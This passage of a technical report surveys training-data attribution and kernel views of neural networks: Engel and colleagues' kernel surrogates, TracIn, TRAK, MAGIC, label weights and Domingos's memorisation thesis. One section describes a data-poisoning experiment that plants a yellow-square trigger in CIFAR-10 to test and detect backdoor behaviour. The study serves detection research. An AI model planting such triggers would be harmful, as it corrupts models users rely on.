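These times are in hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor. Engel and colleagues computed the trace kernel one layer at a time, which they later considered inefficient, so better code would narrow the gap. They recommend the projected trace kernel for classifiers with few classes. Its computation time grows with the number of classes, so the projected pseudo kernel may be the only practical choice when there are very many.

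### A planted trigger

On ordinary test data, a surrogate can agree with the network simply because both have learned the correct labels. A more demanding test is to teach the network a behaviour unrelated to the real classes. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as one target class. They trained a convolutional network on the altered data, then fitted surrogates and tested them on clean images and on images with the square.

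| Kernel | Clean images: τ | Accuracy difference | Triggered images: τ | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.643 | +0.45 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.344 | +0.87 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace | 0.565 | +0.09 | 0.418 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo | 0.554 | +0.07 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 0.430 | −2.73 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
| Last-layer | 0.552 | −3.50 | 0.454 | −81.25 |

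On images with the trigger, a yellow square, the last-layer surrogate's accuracy is 81 points below the network's. The target class must count as the correct answer here, because the trigger makes the network misclassify what the images show. The network has therefore learned to predict the target class when the square is present, and the surrogate mostly fails to reproduce this behavior. The gap on clean images was only 3.5 points, so accuracy on those images gives little indication of the failure.

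Rank correlation does little to reveal this failure either. On triggered images, the last-layer kernel has a correlation of 0.454, higher than that of the projected trace kernel, whose surrogate does respond to the trigger. A surrogate's probabilities can be in a similar order to the network's even when nearly all of them are on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Conversely, the unnormalised trace kernel has almost the same accuracy as the network but a correlation of only 0.125.

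The network's own scores are a linear function of its last-layer features, so some choice of coefficients should reproduce nearly all of its decisions, as Yeh and colleagues' refitted last layer did for VGG-16. The problem may therefore lie in the coefficients that Engel and colleagues obtained by fitting the labels, rather than in a lack of information in the features. The experiment also used only one network.

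They then used each kernel to detect triggered images, flagging an image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the yellow square. Every kernel except the last-layer kernel was nearly perfect. For the last-layer kernel, they report a precision of 1.65% (the share of flagged images that had the trigger) and a recall of 50.61% (the share of triggered images that were flagged). With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, this combination is impossible because there are too few clean images to produce so many false alarms. The two numbers are probably swapped, which would mean that the method found almost none of the triggered images.

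### What agreement can establish

A surrogate's correlation with the network needs a baseline. Engel and colleagues imagine two unrelated classifiers that are both nearly always right. If half the inputs belong to each class and we compare the probabilities of one fixed class, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is close to 1 because the points cluster at the two extremes. Kendall's τ would be about 0.5. Most of the points in Yeh and colleagues' VGG-16 check also lay at the extremes, which weakens the evidence from that check.

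The baseline for the correct class's probability is different. Almost all of these values are near 1, so τ would be close to zero for unrelated models. But networks trained on the same data are related, since they tend to do worse on the same images. The most useful baseline would be the correlation between two networks trained from different random starts. If it were also about 0.7, a surrogate with that correlation would resemble the network it approximates no more than any other good classifier does.

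The coefficients matter as much as the kernel. When Engel and colleagues fitted the ResNet18 surrogates to the network's outputs instead of the labels, the trace kernel's correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.442 and the projected pseudo kernel's rose from 0.407 to 0.671, which reversed their ranking. For BERT, the correlations of all six kernels fell. It is strange that a surrogate trained to imitate the network follows it less closely than one trained on the labels, and Engel and colleagues can only suggest that sharing the network's original training objective helps. A single correlation is not enough to judge how faithful a kernel is, because it also depends on how the coefficients were found.

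A kernel model can also agree with its network on ordinary inputs but disagree on others. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish images of sevens from images of ones, and fitted support-vector machines with the networks' tangent kernels. When they altered the images slightly to cause errors, the support-vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks.

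Even if a surrogate and the network agreed on every prediction, they might reach their answers in different ways. The surrogate adds up similarities to training examples, weighted by coefficients chosen after the network is trained, while the network computes its output from its parameters. Engel and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the same "reasoning" in both, and propose using kernels from several points in training to approximate the path kernel more closely.

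There is less evidence for larger models. Wang and colleagues compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 training examples per task, and reported only accuracy. In all three domains, the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the threshold Malladi and colleagues used. The last column of the table gives the model's average accuracy on the same tasks before fine-tuning.

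| Domain | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 77.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Legal | 52.4% | 54.5% | 58.9% |
| Psychological | 85.1% | 88.4% | 78.8% |

The original model also passes the test in every domain, although it has learned nothing from the training examples. In the financial and legal domains, it is more accurate than the kernel. These results do not show that the kernel reproduces what fine-tuning changed. Comparing the three models' answers to each question would be a better test, especially on the questions where fine-tuning changed the original model's answer.

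## What does a training example's term in the sum tell us?

A training example's term in the exact sum is its contribution, the amount by which its updates moved the prediction during the actual training run. Someone who asks which data are responsible for a prediction often wants the removal effect instead, which is the final prediction minus the prediction the model would make if retrained without the example. The two numbers can differ in size and even in sign.

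### Two copies of one example

Suppose we train the linear model f(x) = wx, starting from w = 0, on two copies of the point x = 1 with label 1. Both copies push w upwards equally, and w approaches 1, so each contributes 0.5 to the final prediction of 1. If we remove one copy and retrain, w still approaches 1, only more slowly. The removal effect of either copy is therefore zero, although removing both would change the prediction from 1 to 0.

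The disagreement develops during training. Under gradient flow up to time T, the prediction is 1 − e^(−2T) with both copies and 1 − e^(−T) with one.

| Training time T | Prediction with both copies | Contribution of each | Removal effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.432 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.047 |

At T = 0.1 the two measures nearly agree, because the remaining copy has had little time to compensate for the missing one. By T = 3 it compensates almost fully.

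The same thing happens in any model. Let C_i be example i's contribution in the original run and C_i′ its contribution in a run without example j. Both runs start from the same untrained model, so the offsets cancel and

removal effect of j = C_j + Σ_{i≠j} (C_i − C_i′).

For the two copies, this is 0.5 + (0.5 − 1) = 0. Removing an example changes the parameters from the first step that would have used it. From then on, the other examples have different loss derivatives and, in a nonlinear network, different gradients, so every other term in the sum can change.

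These changes can outweigh the contribution. In the linear regression at the start of this report, x₂ contributes −1 to the prediction of 5 at the query (2, 0, 1). Without x₂, the model would predict 4.5, so the removal effect of x₂ is +0.5. Including x₂ raises the coefficient of x₁ from 1.5 to 2, which adds 1.5 to the prediction and more than offsets the −1.

Contributions always add up to the total change in the prediction, but the effects of removing examples need not add up to any particular total. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) studies this for whole training tasks. It treats performance as a function of which tasks are included and expands it to second order to capture interactions, such as two tasks that can replace each other. On a simple classification problem with small interactions, a linear formula for the effect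 of each example had a correlation of 0.98 with actual retraining. For examples near the decision boundary of a small network, the effect of a group could not be split into separate effects of its members.

Which measure is better depends on the purpose. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers removal the worse test when a dataset contains copies or near copies, because deleting one may have no effect even though the copies matter together. Measuring contributions gives both copies credit. But someone deciding whether to delete an example needs to know the effect of removing it, and a contribution of 0.5 would be a poor estimate of that effect.

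### Weights on labels instead of loss derivatives

Because the sum weights each example by its loss derivative, the contributions of examples that the model cannot fit together can keep growing after the prediction settles. Suppose the two copies of x = 1 have labels 1 and 0. The prediction settles at 0.5, but neither loss derivative goes to zero, so longer training makes one contribution more positive and the other more negative. At T = 10 they are 5.25 and −4.75. At T = 20 they are 10.25 and −9.75, while the prediction is still 0.5. In the earlier network with one training example, by contrast, the contribution settled when the prediction did.

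Another option is to write the prediction as a weighted sum of the labels. With labels 1 and 0, each label has a weight of 0.5, however long training continues after the prediction has settled. Jeffares and colleagues obtain such weights for networks trained with squared error. Their method starts from the start-of-step sum, in which each update is proportional to label minus prediction. The prediction in that expression is itself the result of earlier updates, so one can substitute those updates into it, back to the untrained network. The result is

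f(x; θ_S) ≈ c(x) + Σ_i ω_i(x) y_i,

where c(x) depends on the untrained network's outputs and the kernels, and the label weights ω_i(x) depend only on the kernels and the learning rate.

For full-batch training the substitution takes a simple form. Let Ω_s be the N × N table whose row j contains the label weights for the prediction at x_j after s steps, with Ω_0 = 0. Then

Ω_{s+1} = Ω_s + ηK_s(I − Ω_s), and ω_{s+1}(x) = ω_s(x) + ηK_s(x, X)(I − Ω_s) for the query.

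The factor I − Ω_s removes the part of each label that the model has already fitted. With η = 0.25, each of the two copies has a weight of 0.25 after one step, 0.375 after two and 0.4375 after three, and the weight approaches 0.5.

### What happens if a label changes?

It is tempting to read ω_i(x) as the amount by which the prediction would change if label i rose by 1. In a linear model this is correct, because the kernel is the same whatever the labels are. For the linear regression with x₁ and x₂, we now have four different measures of an example's importance at the query (2, 0, 1):

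| Measure | x₁ (label 3) | x₂ (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | −1 |
| Label weight times label | 5 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of raising the label by 1 | 1.67 | −0.33 |

In a network, the labels also affect the kernels. Changing a label changes the loss derivatives, and therefore the path the parameters take and the gradients along it. The label weights describe only the original path.

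The small network f(x) = a(w·x) shows the size of the error. After training on (1, 0) with label 1, it predicts 1 at (0, 1), and the label weight there is 2/3. If we use this weight to estimate the prediction for a label of 4, we get 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3. Retraining with that label gives 2, because the prediction at (0, 1) ends at the square root of the label. Even for very small changes to the original label, the prediction changes by 1/2 of the change in the label, not 2/3.

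### Counting effective parameters

The label weights are still useful for describing what a network has learned. Jeffares and colleagues use them to calculate the effective number of parameters for a set of inputs,

p = N × (average over the inputs of Σ_i ω_i(x)²).

p is 1 when every prediction is the plain average of all N labels, with each weight equal to 1/N, and p is N when every prediction copies a single label. A larger p means the model smooths less across the labels. The calculation needs no test labels, so one can compare p on the training inputs with p on new ones.

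They first applied it to double descent, in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises as they become just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, p kept rising on the training images but fell on test images once the networks were wide enough for an exact fit. By this measure, the largest networks make simpler predictions on new images than medium-sized ones do, even though they fit the training images more closely.

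Their other application was grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but improves on new data only much later. They repeated two earlier experiments, one on polynomial regression and one on MNIST digits with unusually large initial weights. In both, the late improvement on test data coincided with a growing gap between p on training inputs and p on test inputs. With ordinary initial weights on MNIST, the network generalised after about 100 steps instead of about 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

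These correlations do not establish what causes the delay. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves that a delay of any length can occur even when the kernel never changes, because training fits some patterns much faster than others. Amir also proves that one cannot in general tell from the training dynamics alone whether or when a model will generalise. That depends on how changes in the training outputs affect predictions on new inputs, and on whether they move those predictions towards the right answers. The label weights on test inputs include the effect on new predictions, but p adds up the squares of these weights, so it contains no information about whether the predictions are right.

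### TracIn

Garima and colleagues published their method, TracIn, in the same year as Domingos's theorem but some months earlier. They start with training that uses one example per step. An example's influence on a query is then the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that used the example, and the influences of all the examples add up to the whole drop in the query's loss. For small steps, the drop in one step is approximately

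η ∇ℓ(query; θ_s)·∇ℓ(example; θ_s),

where ℓ is the loss. With mini-batches, each example in the batch gets its own share of this form. Added up over training, these terms are a finite-step version of the loss path kernel. A positive score means that the example reduced the query's loss, and Garima and colleagues call such an example a proponent. An opponent has a negative score.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) makes the same distinction between earlier methods, which define influence through changes to the training set, and TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and tracks the model over the course of training.

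The usual version of TracIn adds up the products at only a few saved checkpoints, each standing for all the training since the previous one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may reduce accuracy, and in the small network the error is large. With label 1 for the query (0, 1), the true sum up to T = 3 is 0.125, but checkpoints at times 1, 2 and 3 give only 0.040 because most of the learning happened before the first one. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. In their MNIST experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did.

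"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn mainly by looking for wrong labels. After changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, it ranks the training images by self-influence, the score of an image on its own loss. An image with a wrong label tends to have a large loss gradient, so it should rank high. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for two other methods. This is good evidence that the scores help to clean data, but the experiment does not test whether they predict the effect of removing training examples.

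The checkpoint formula also gives a score to examples that the network never trained on. Garima and colleagues interpret this score as the approximate influence the example would have had if the network had trained on it at each checkpoint. A high score is therefore not evidence that an example was in the training data.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, set out to estimate removal effects. Their method replaces the network with its linear approximation at the end of training, which turns the problem into logistic regression on the parameter gradients. It then shortens each gradient by random projection. For logistic regression, statisticians have a standard approximation for the effect of leaving out one example. With φ(x) as the query's projected gradient, φ_i as example i's, and Φ as the table of all the φ_i, the simplified score is

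φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. The last factor is the size of the loss derivative at the end of training. Apart from this factor, the formula is a similarity between the query and the example under one fixed kernel.

The inverse matrix accounts for how the other examples would compensate. The corresponding formula for linear regression is exact, and it gives the correct removal effects for the two copies of x = 1. When both labels are 1, each copy's final error is zero, so its score is also zero. When the labels are 1 and 0, the copy with label 0 scores −0.5, matching the rise in the prediction from 0.5 to 1 when that copy is removed. By contrast, its contribution at T = 10 was −4.75.

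Park and colleagues also average the scores over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, partly to deal with duplicates. A random half of the data often contains one copy without the other, and removing that copy then has a large effect. If the other copy is present half the time, the average effect of removal for the pair with label 1 is 0.5, the same as the contribution. Averaging over subsets can bring the two measures closer together, but the average no longer measures the effect of deleting one copy from the full dataset.

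### Retraining tests

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to compare such methods. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and record each retrained model's output on a query. They predict each output by adding up the scores that the method gives to the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranks the retrained models' outputs correctly for every query, and random scores give about 0.

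TRAK reached 0.355 on CIFAR-10 with subsets containing half the data. Park and colleagues also compared the scores from several methods with scores fitted directly to the outputs of many retrained models. The rank correlation with the fitted scores was 0.26 for TRAK and 0.00 for TracIn. TracIn may have failed partly because it used only a few checkpoints, but the duplicate example shows that even exact contributions can fail such a test.

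Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, get much closer to the truth by differentiating through training itself. They give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, normally 1, and calculate how the final prediction would respond to a small change in each weight. The calculation runs backwards through all the training steps. For plain gradient descent, example i's share at step s is

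−η g_i(s) ∇f(x_i; θ_s)·Δ_{s+1},

where Δ_{s+1} is the gradient of the final prediction with respect to the parameters just after that step. A contribution has almost the same form, but with the query's gradient at that point in training in place of Δ_{s+1}. The contribution measures the immediate effect of a step, while MAGIC's derivative also includes everything that later training did to strengthen or undo it.

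Ilyas and Engstrom retrain with the same initial parameters and batch order, so they predict how one particular model would have changed. This suits questions about a recorded run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, using 300 retrained models for each fraction of data removed.

| Test of MAGIC | Model and data | Data removed | Score |
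|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 5% | 0.996 |

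In the first test, earlier methods, including TRAK, scored only about 0.25. On Gemma-2B they did no better than guessing.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed from the image classifier's training set, because a derivative describes small changes. The two copies of x = 1 are an extreme case, since removing one removes half the data. At T = 3, the derivative predicts a removal effect of 0.007, but the true effect is 0.047. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to the weights, but many standard training procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are often enough to fix this, but the scores then omit the effect of the data used in those steps.

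Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce this by running the pass on combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. With 100 passes for 500 queries, their best method for predicting the effect of removing data scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model with 1% of the data removed. These scores are far below the full method's but better than those of the alternatives they tried with the same amount of computation.

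A high score in these tests is evidence that predictions about random removals are reliable. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 takes out 500 images, so the test measures many small effects added together. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing one chosen image, or the five images with the highest scores.

### How evenly the contributions are spread

A list of the most important training examples explains a prediction well if those few examples account for most of it. Engel and colleagues checked whether this was true of their kernel surrogates, which agreed only partly with the networks. They defined an example's contribution to a class score as its coefficient times its kernel value, plus an equal share of the offset. In every case they plotted, the contributions from each class clustered around that class's average, and no small group of examples dominated. They conclude that showing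 only the top examples, without the whole distribution, can mislead.

Suppose that, of 5,000 training images of cats, five each add 0.02 to a query's "cat" score and the rest each add 0.002. Each of the top five adds ten times as much as any other image, but together they supply only about 1% of the total. Listing just those five would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on a few close matches.

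The even spread depends partly on cosine normalisation, which gives every gradient the same length. Engel and colleagues found that without it, most contributions lay in a narrower range, so the outliers stood out more. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes how TracIn can overestimate the influence of training examples with unusually large gradients. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists for a similar reason. These examples had high scores for many unrelated queries.

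However, an exact account of a training run includes the lengths of the gradients in the sum, so the exact contributions may not be spread as evenly as Engel and colleagues found.

Removal effects seem to be less evenly spread. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a network's output on a test example often depends on only a few training examples, when dependence is measured by removal, so TRAK sets small scores to zero. The two findings are compatible. Thousands of ordinary cat pictures can each contribute to a prediction even if removing any one of them would change little, because the others can replace it. Removing a rare picture with no substitute can change the prediction a lot.

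### Reading a large term, a negative term and a top-five list

A large positive term in the exact sum means that updates from this example raised this output by that amount in the recorded run. The amount also depends on the path used to join the saved parameters. Training without the example might still have led to the same prediction. The example may have many near copies that would have had a similar effect, or its term may be large because it conflicts with another example whose large negative term cancels it. Looking at the terms of similar examples together helps detect both cases.

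A term can also be large because of the query. The tangent kernel has no upper limit, so a query with a very long gradient makes all the terms larger. Jeffares and colleagues compared networks with gradient-boosted trees, whose predictions are sums of the same form but with kernel values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. On housing data, as the test inputs became more unusual, the network's kernel values became more extreme relative to those on the training data, and its error grew faster than that of the trees. Large terms at an unusual query may therefore indicate an unreliable prediction rather than strong evidence in the data.

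A negative term means that the example's updates lowered the output, not that the example is harmful or mislabelled. The example may have corrected an overshoot caused by other examples, as x₂ did in the linear regression. Removing x₂ there would have lowered the prediction further. With TracIn, the sign refers to the loss, so a negative score means that the example increased the query's loss.

A top-five list is most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Garima and colleagues looked up the main opponents of an encyclopedia article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president whom the classifier correctly labelled as an office holder. The opponents were articles about a poet and two musicians, all labelled as artists, and all three articles mentioned politics. This suggests that the overlap between artists and politicians in the data makes the task harder, and one could check this by looking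 at more such articles. Before relying on a list, a user should also check what share of the total its examples supply.

Retraining the model without the listed examples tests whether they were necessary. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and looked for the ones that had taught it particular facts. A simple text search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that stated the facts. But when they removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% when they removed the texts found by the search. Removing all the texts labelled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%.

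## Does the sum show that networks memorise instead of learning features?

Domingos interprets the sum over training examples as a description of memory. Researchers often credit deep learning's success to its ability to discover new representations of the data. Domingos contrasts this with a kernel machine, which "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". He argues that if a trained network is approximately a kernel machine, its weights are a superposition of the training examples, and it predicts by matching the query against them. This would cast doubt on the idea that networks discover representations.

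Domingos's kernel compares parameter gradients, not raw inputs. These gradients depend on the architecture, so the kernel already contains some knowledge of the task. In the slides for his talk, Domingos lists representation learning among the directions for further research, so he seems to regard the question as open.

### What the weights contain

The superposition is real. Adding up all the parameter changes under gradient flow gives

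θ_T = θ_0 − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ g_i(t) ∇f(x_i; θ_t) dt.

The terms are just multiples of the training inputs in linear regression, but in a deeper network they are built from gradients, which depend on what the network has learned by time t.

A superposition need not preserve the individual examples. The small network f(x) = a(w·x), trained on (1, 0) with label 1, ends with a = 1 and w = (1, 1). If we train it on (2, 0) with label 2 instead, the parameters follow the same path four times as fast and end at the same values, so nobody could tell from the final weights which example the network had seen. Some networks may store recoverable copies of examples, but showing that they do requires a separate test.

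### A lookup table obeys the same formula

The main objection to Domingos's conclusion is that the sum is exact for every differentiable model under gradient flow, whether the model memorises or not. For example, a lookup table with one parameter for each possible input, all starting at zero, has a tangent kernel that is 1 between an input and itself and 0 between different inputs. Training sets the prediction at each training input to its label and leaves every other prediction at zero, which is pure memorisation. The sum is exact for this table and also for a linear regression that has found the correct rule.

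These models differ in their kernels. In the small network, the normalised tangent kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.63 before training. After training on (1, 0), it is 0.50 if the label was 1 and 0.32 if the label was 4. The training label therefore affects how similar the two inputs are under the kernel, which cannot happen in the lookup table or in linear regression. Learned features appear in the sum as such changes to the kernel.

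A change in the kernel does not prove that a network has learned useful features, because a network that fits random labels can change its kernel too. For the features to be useful, the new similarities must also hold for inputs outside the training data.

Courtois and colleagues mostly side with Domingos and describe networks as sophisticated kernel machines that interpolate between known data. Bell and colleagues conclude from their exact version of the theorem that a network mainly learns a transformation of the input space from a wide range of examples, after which the remaining calculation is trivial. This is close to the usual account of representation learning. Guo and colleagues combine the two views by describing training as storing information in a changing set of gradient features, and prediction as retrieving it. All three interpretations are compatible with the same formula,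 so choosing between them requires evidence about the kernel.

### Kernel machines that learn features

Being a kernel machine does not exclude learning features either. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that networks learn features by giving more weight to the input directions that most affect their output. It measures this with the average gradient outer product, the average over the examples of

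∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ,

where the derivatives are with respect to the input instead of the parameters. In the small network this matrix is a²wwᵀ. Before training, its diagonal entry for the first coordinate is a quarter of the entry for the second. After training on (1, 0) with label 1, the two are equal, so the network has become relatively more sensitive to the coordinate it needed.

A kernel machine can also learn features using the same matrix. One fits the machine, calculates the matrix from its predictions, uses the matrix to reweight the inputs inside the kernel, and fits the machine again. The paper calls this a Recursive Feature Machine and reports state-of-the-art performance. Each round is ordinary kernel fitting, but after the first round the kernel depends on the labels.

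A more precise version of Domingos's doubt is that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture already provides. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* proves a result of this kind. Random features are the outputs of randomly chosen functions that stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights used to sum them. If mini-batch SGD can learn a model without any assumptions about the distribution of inputs, then with high probability a weighted sum of a moderate (polynomial) number of random features can also approximate the target function. The theorem suggests that feature learning gives a large advantage only by exploiting structure in the inputs. It does not limit what networks learn from photographs or text, which have a great deal of structure.

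This seems to conflict with Barzilai's theorem, in which a network learns certain rules under any input distribution while every fixed feature map of moderate size fails. But the number of random features also depends on the numerical precision of training, so both results could hold if Barzilai's network needs very precise gradients.

### Which inputs does a trained kernel treat as similar?

Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer tanh network on two functions of a single number, a sine wave and a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1. Nearby inputs had similar gradients after training on the sine wave, but after training on the square wave, nearby inputs on opposite sides of a jump could have very different gradients. The architecture was the same, so this is direct evidence that the target function shaped the kernel. The identity alone does not predict this effect, since it would also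 hold for a kernel that ignored the target.

Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. For 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten from each class, the normalised tangent kernel had no clear class structure before training. After training, its values were high between images of the same class and close to zero between images of different classes. This pattern would be stronger evidence of general features if it appeared in images that the network had not trained on, because fitting arbitrary labels could also produce it among training images.

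Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They trained a linear classifier on the parameter gradients of a network that had learned to separate a circle from the disk inside it. The classifier's boundary closely matched the true one, both on this task and on a stretched version where a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs did less well. But as Courtois and colleagues point out, if a network's last layer is linear, its output is a linear function of its parameter gradients. In the small network, the gradient is (w·x, ax₁, ax₂), and multiplying its first entry by a gives the prediction. So if a network of this kind classifies every example correctly, its gradients must be linearly separable, even if it has memorised the labels.

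Bell and colleagues examined the exact path kernel for their three-class problem with 100-dimensional inputs. They used the centre of each class as a query and plotted its kernel values with all the training points. The values did not follow ordinary distance, so they think the network had learned a transformation of the space. Some training points near the boundaries between classes also had larger values than others in their class. They attribute this to late training, when only the points the network still gets wrong continue to affect it. Because of the log-softmax, their kernel also includes the size of each example's error, so a large value can reflect how hard an example was to classify as well as how closely it resembles the query.

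Bell and colleagues also used the kernel in a Gaussian process to estimate the uncertainty of predictions on a grid around the training points. In most directions, the kernel values rose and the estimated uncertainty fell with distance from the data, which is the opposite of what people who choose kernels by hand usually want.

A network can assign high confidence to a query that does not closely match any stored example. In the small network, the tangent kernel with (1, 0) after training is 2 at (1, 0) and 20 at (10, 0), because the network's gradients grow in proportion to the input. A Gaussian kernel between (1, 0) and (10, 0) would be practically zero. Large kernel values can produce large class scores, which then become probabilities close to 0 or 1.

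### Does a kernel machine have to fail far from its data?

How far a kernel machine can extrapolate depends on whether its kernel suits the task, although Domingos's interpretation suggests that networks should predict well near their training data and poorly elsewhere. For example, linear regression trained from zero initial weights is a kernel machine in the strict sense. If the true rule is linear and the training inputs cover every direction, its predictions are correct at any distance from the training data.

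Courtois and colleagues tested this on tasks with a known correct algorithm. In the simplest task, the network had to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points within 0.5 of its centre. It classified all 1,024 training points correctly and put the boundary at a radius of about 0.75, halfway between the classes. The points most similar to a query under the final kernel were mostly the same as its nearest neighbours in ordinary distance.

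A second task required more than finding near neighbours. Each input was a row of 64 zeros and ones with exactly two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. The network trained on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible rows and then classified all 2,016 correctly, including the 992 that a lookup table would have had to guess.

The kernel only partly explained this success. Two rows were most similar when they had exactly one 1 in the same position, but such rows can have different labels. For example, ones at positions 10 and 20 do not enclose the middle, while ones at 10 and 40 do. Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from the similarities how the network separated the classes. They tested the network on every possible input, which established that it had learned the rule.

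The next task was to fill in the gaps between pairs of ones in a row of 128 positions. A simple algorithm moves from left to right and checks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Courtois and colleagues designed a convolutional network that could carry out this algorithm exactly, then trained it on 10,000 rows. The outcome depended heavily on the details of the network:

- With a width setting of at least 8, it learned the algorithm. After training on rows with ten ones, its error on rows with twenty was about 10⁻⁷.
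- With a smaller width, it never found the solution unless training started very close to it.
- With many extra parameters, it found an approximate solution. After training on rows with ten ones, its error was about 10⁻³ on other rows with ten and 10⁻² on rows with twenty.

In the last experiment, the two-dimensional version, a U-Net (a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales) received the outline of a shape and had to fill it in. After training on 10,000 shapes, its output overlapped the correct answer by 99.8% on average, measured as the area in common divided by the total area covered by either. It also filled in some difficult new shapes perfectly. But on one much more complicated shape the overlap was only 51%, so it had not learned the general algorithm.

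These failures support Domingos less strongly than Courtois and colleagues suggest, because networks of the same general kind also learned exact rules in some of the experiments. The researchers could not compute the kernel for the U-Net, which they had trained with a more complex optimiser than gradient descent, so they did not trace its failure to the similarities in the sum. The experiments do show that training often fails to find a general algorithm that the network can represent, but the identity holds whether or not training finds one.

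### Gradients that training never reached

The sum does imply that a query's prediction never changes if its gradient is at right angles to every training gradient throughout training, because all its terms are then zero. In the linear regression with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the query (1, 1, −1) meets this condition, so training from zero leaves its prediction at zero, whatever the labels are.

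Guo and colleagues built a ReLU network in which this happens to part of the gradient. It has six hidden units and learns the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit is active only when the input exceeds its threshold. In one version all six thresholds start at 1, and in the other the sixth starts at 2. No training input activates the sixth unit in the second version, so its parameters never change. At x = 3 that unit is active and adds an untrained amount to the prediction. The second version's test error stayed higher than the first's.

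They detect the problem by counting the independent directions among the gradients, a number known as the rank. Adding the test inputs to the training inputs increased the rank in the second version but not in the first. This rank gap pinpoints the problem in a network with six hidden units, but it would be less useful in a large one. In a network with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, almost any new image would add a direction, including images that the network classifies correctly. It is therefore more important to measure how much of the gradient lies outside the training directions than to check whether any of it does.

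They also prove that the error left after training lies close to the directions that the kernel cannot correct. The proof averages the loss over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, so it describes the error that remains even with unlimited data rather than errors caused by having too few examples.

Guo and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images gave mixed results. When they trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients of those digits formed separate clusters, but those of 5 to 9 did not. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised seven printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly. Accuracy tended to be higher where the gradients of printed and handwritten digits were more similar. The letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to every digit. They conclude that the network mainly memorises and interpolates, but the results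 for printed digits suggest some transfer to a new style. Low similarity also seems right for a letter, since no digit would be a correct answer.

Low similarity can help detect inputs unlike the training data. In his 2024 dissertation, Bell takes the training gradients at the end of training and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation. He then scores a new input by the length of its gradient's projection onto these directions, which doesn't require a label for the input. As a proof of concept, he plots the scores for MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. He does not compare the method with other detectors on standard benchmarks.

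Bell also argues that several successful detectors already use parts of the same decomposition. The connection is clearest for GradOrth, which projects last-layer gradients onto the main directions found in the training data. It is looser for ASH, which sets a network's smaller activations to zero. Bell argues that large activations go with large gradients, which makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent. The identity gives a reason to use training gradients as the reference, because any part of a query's gradient outside their span cannot affect what the model learned about that query.

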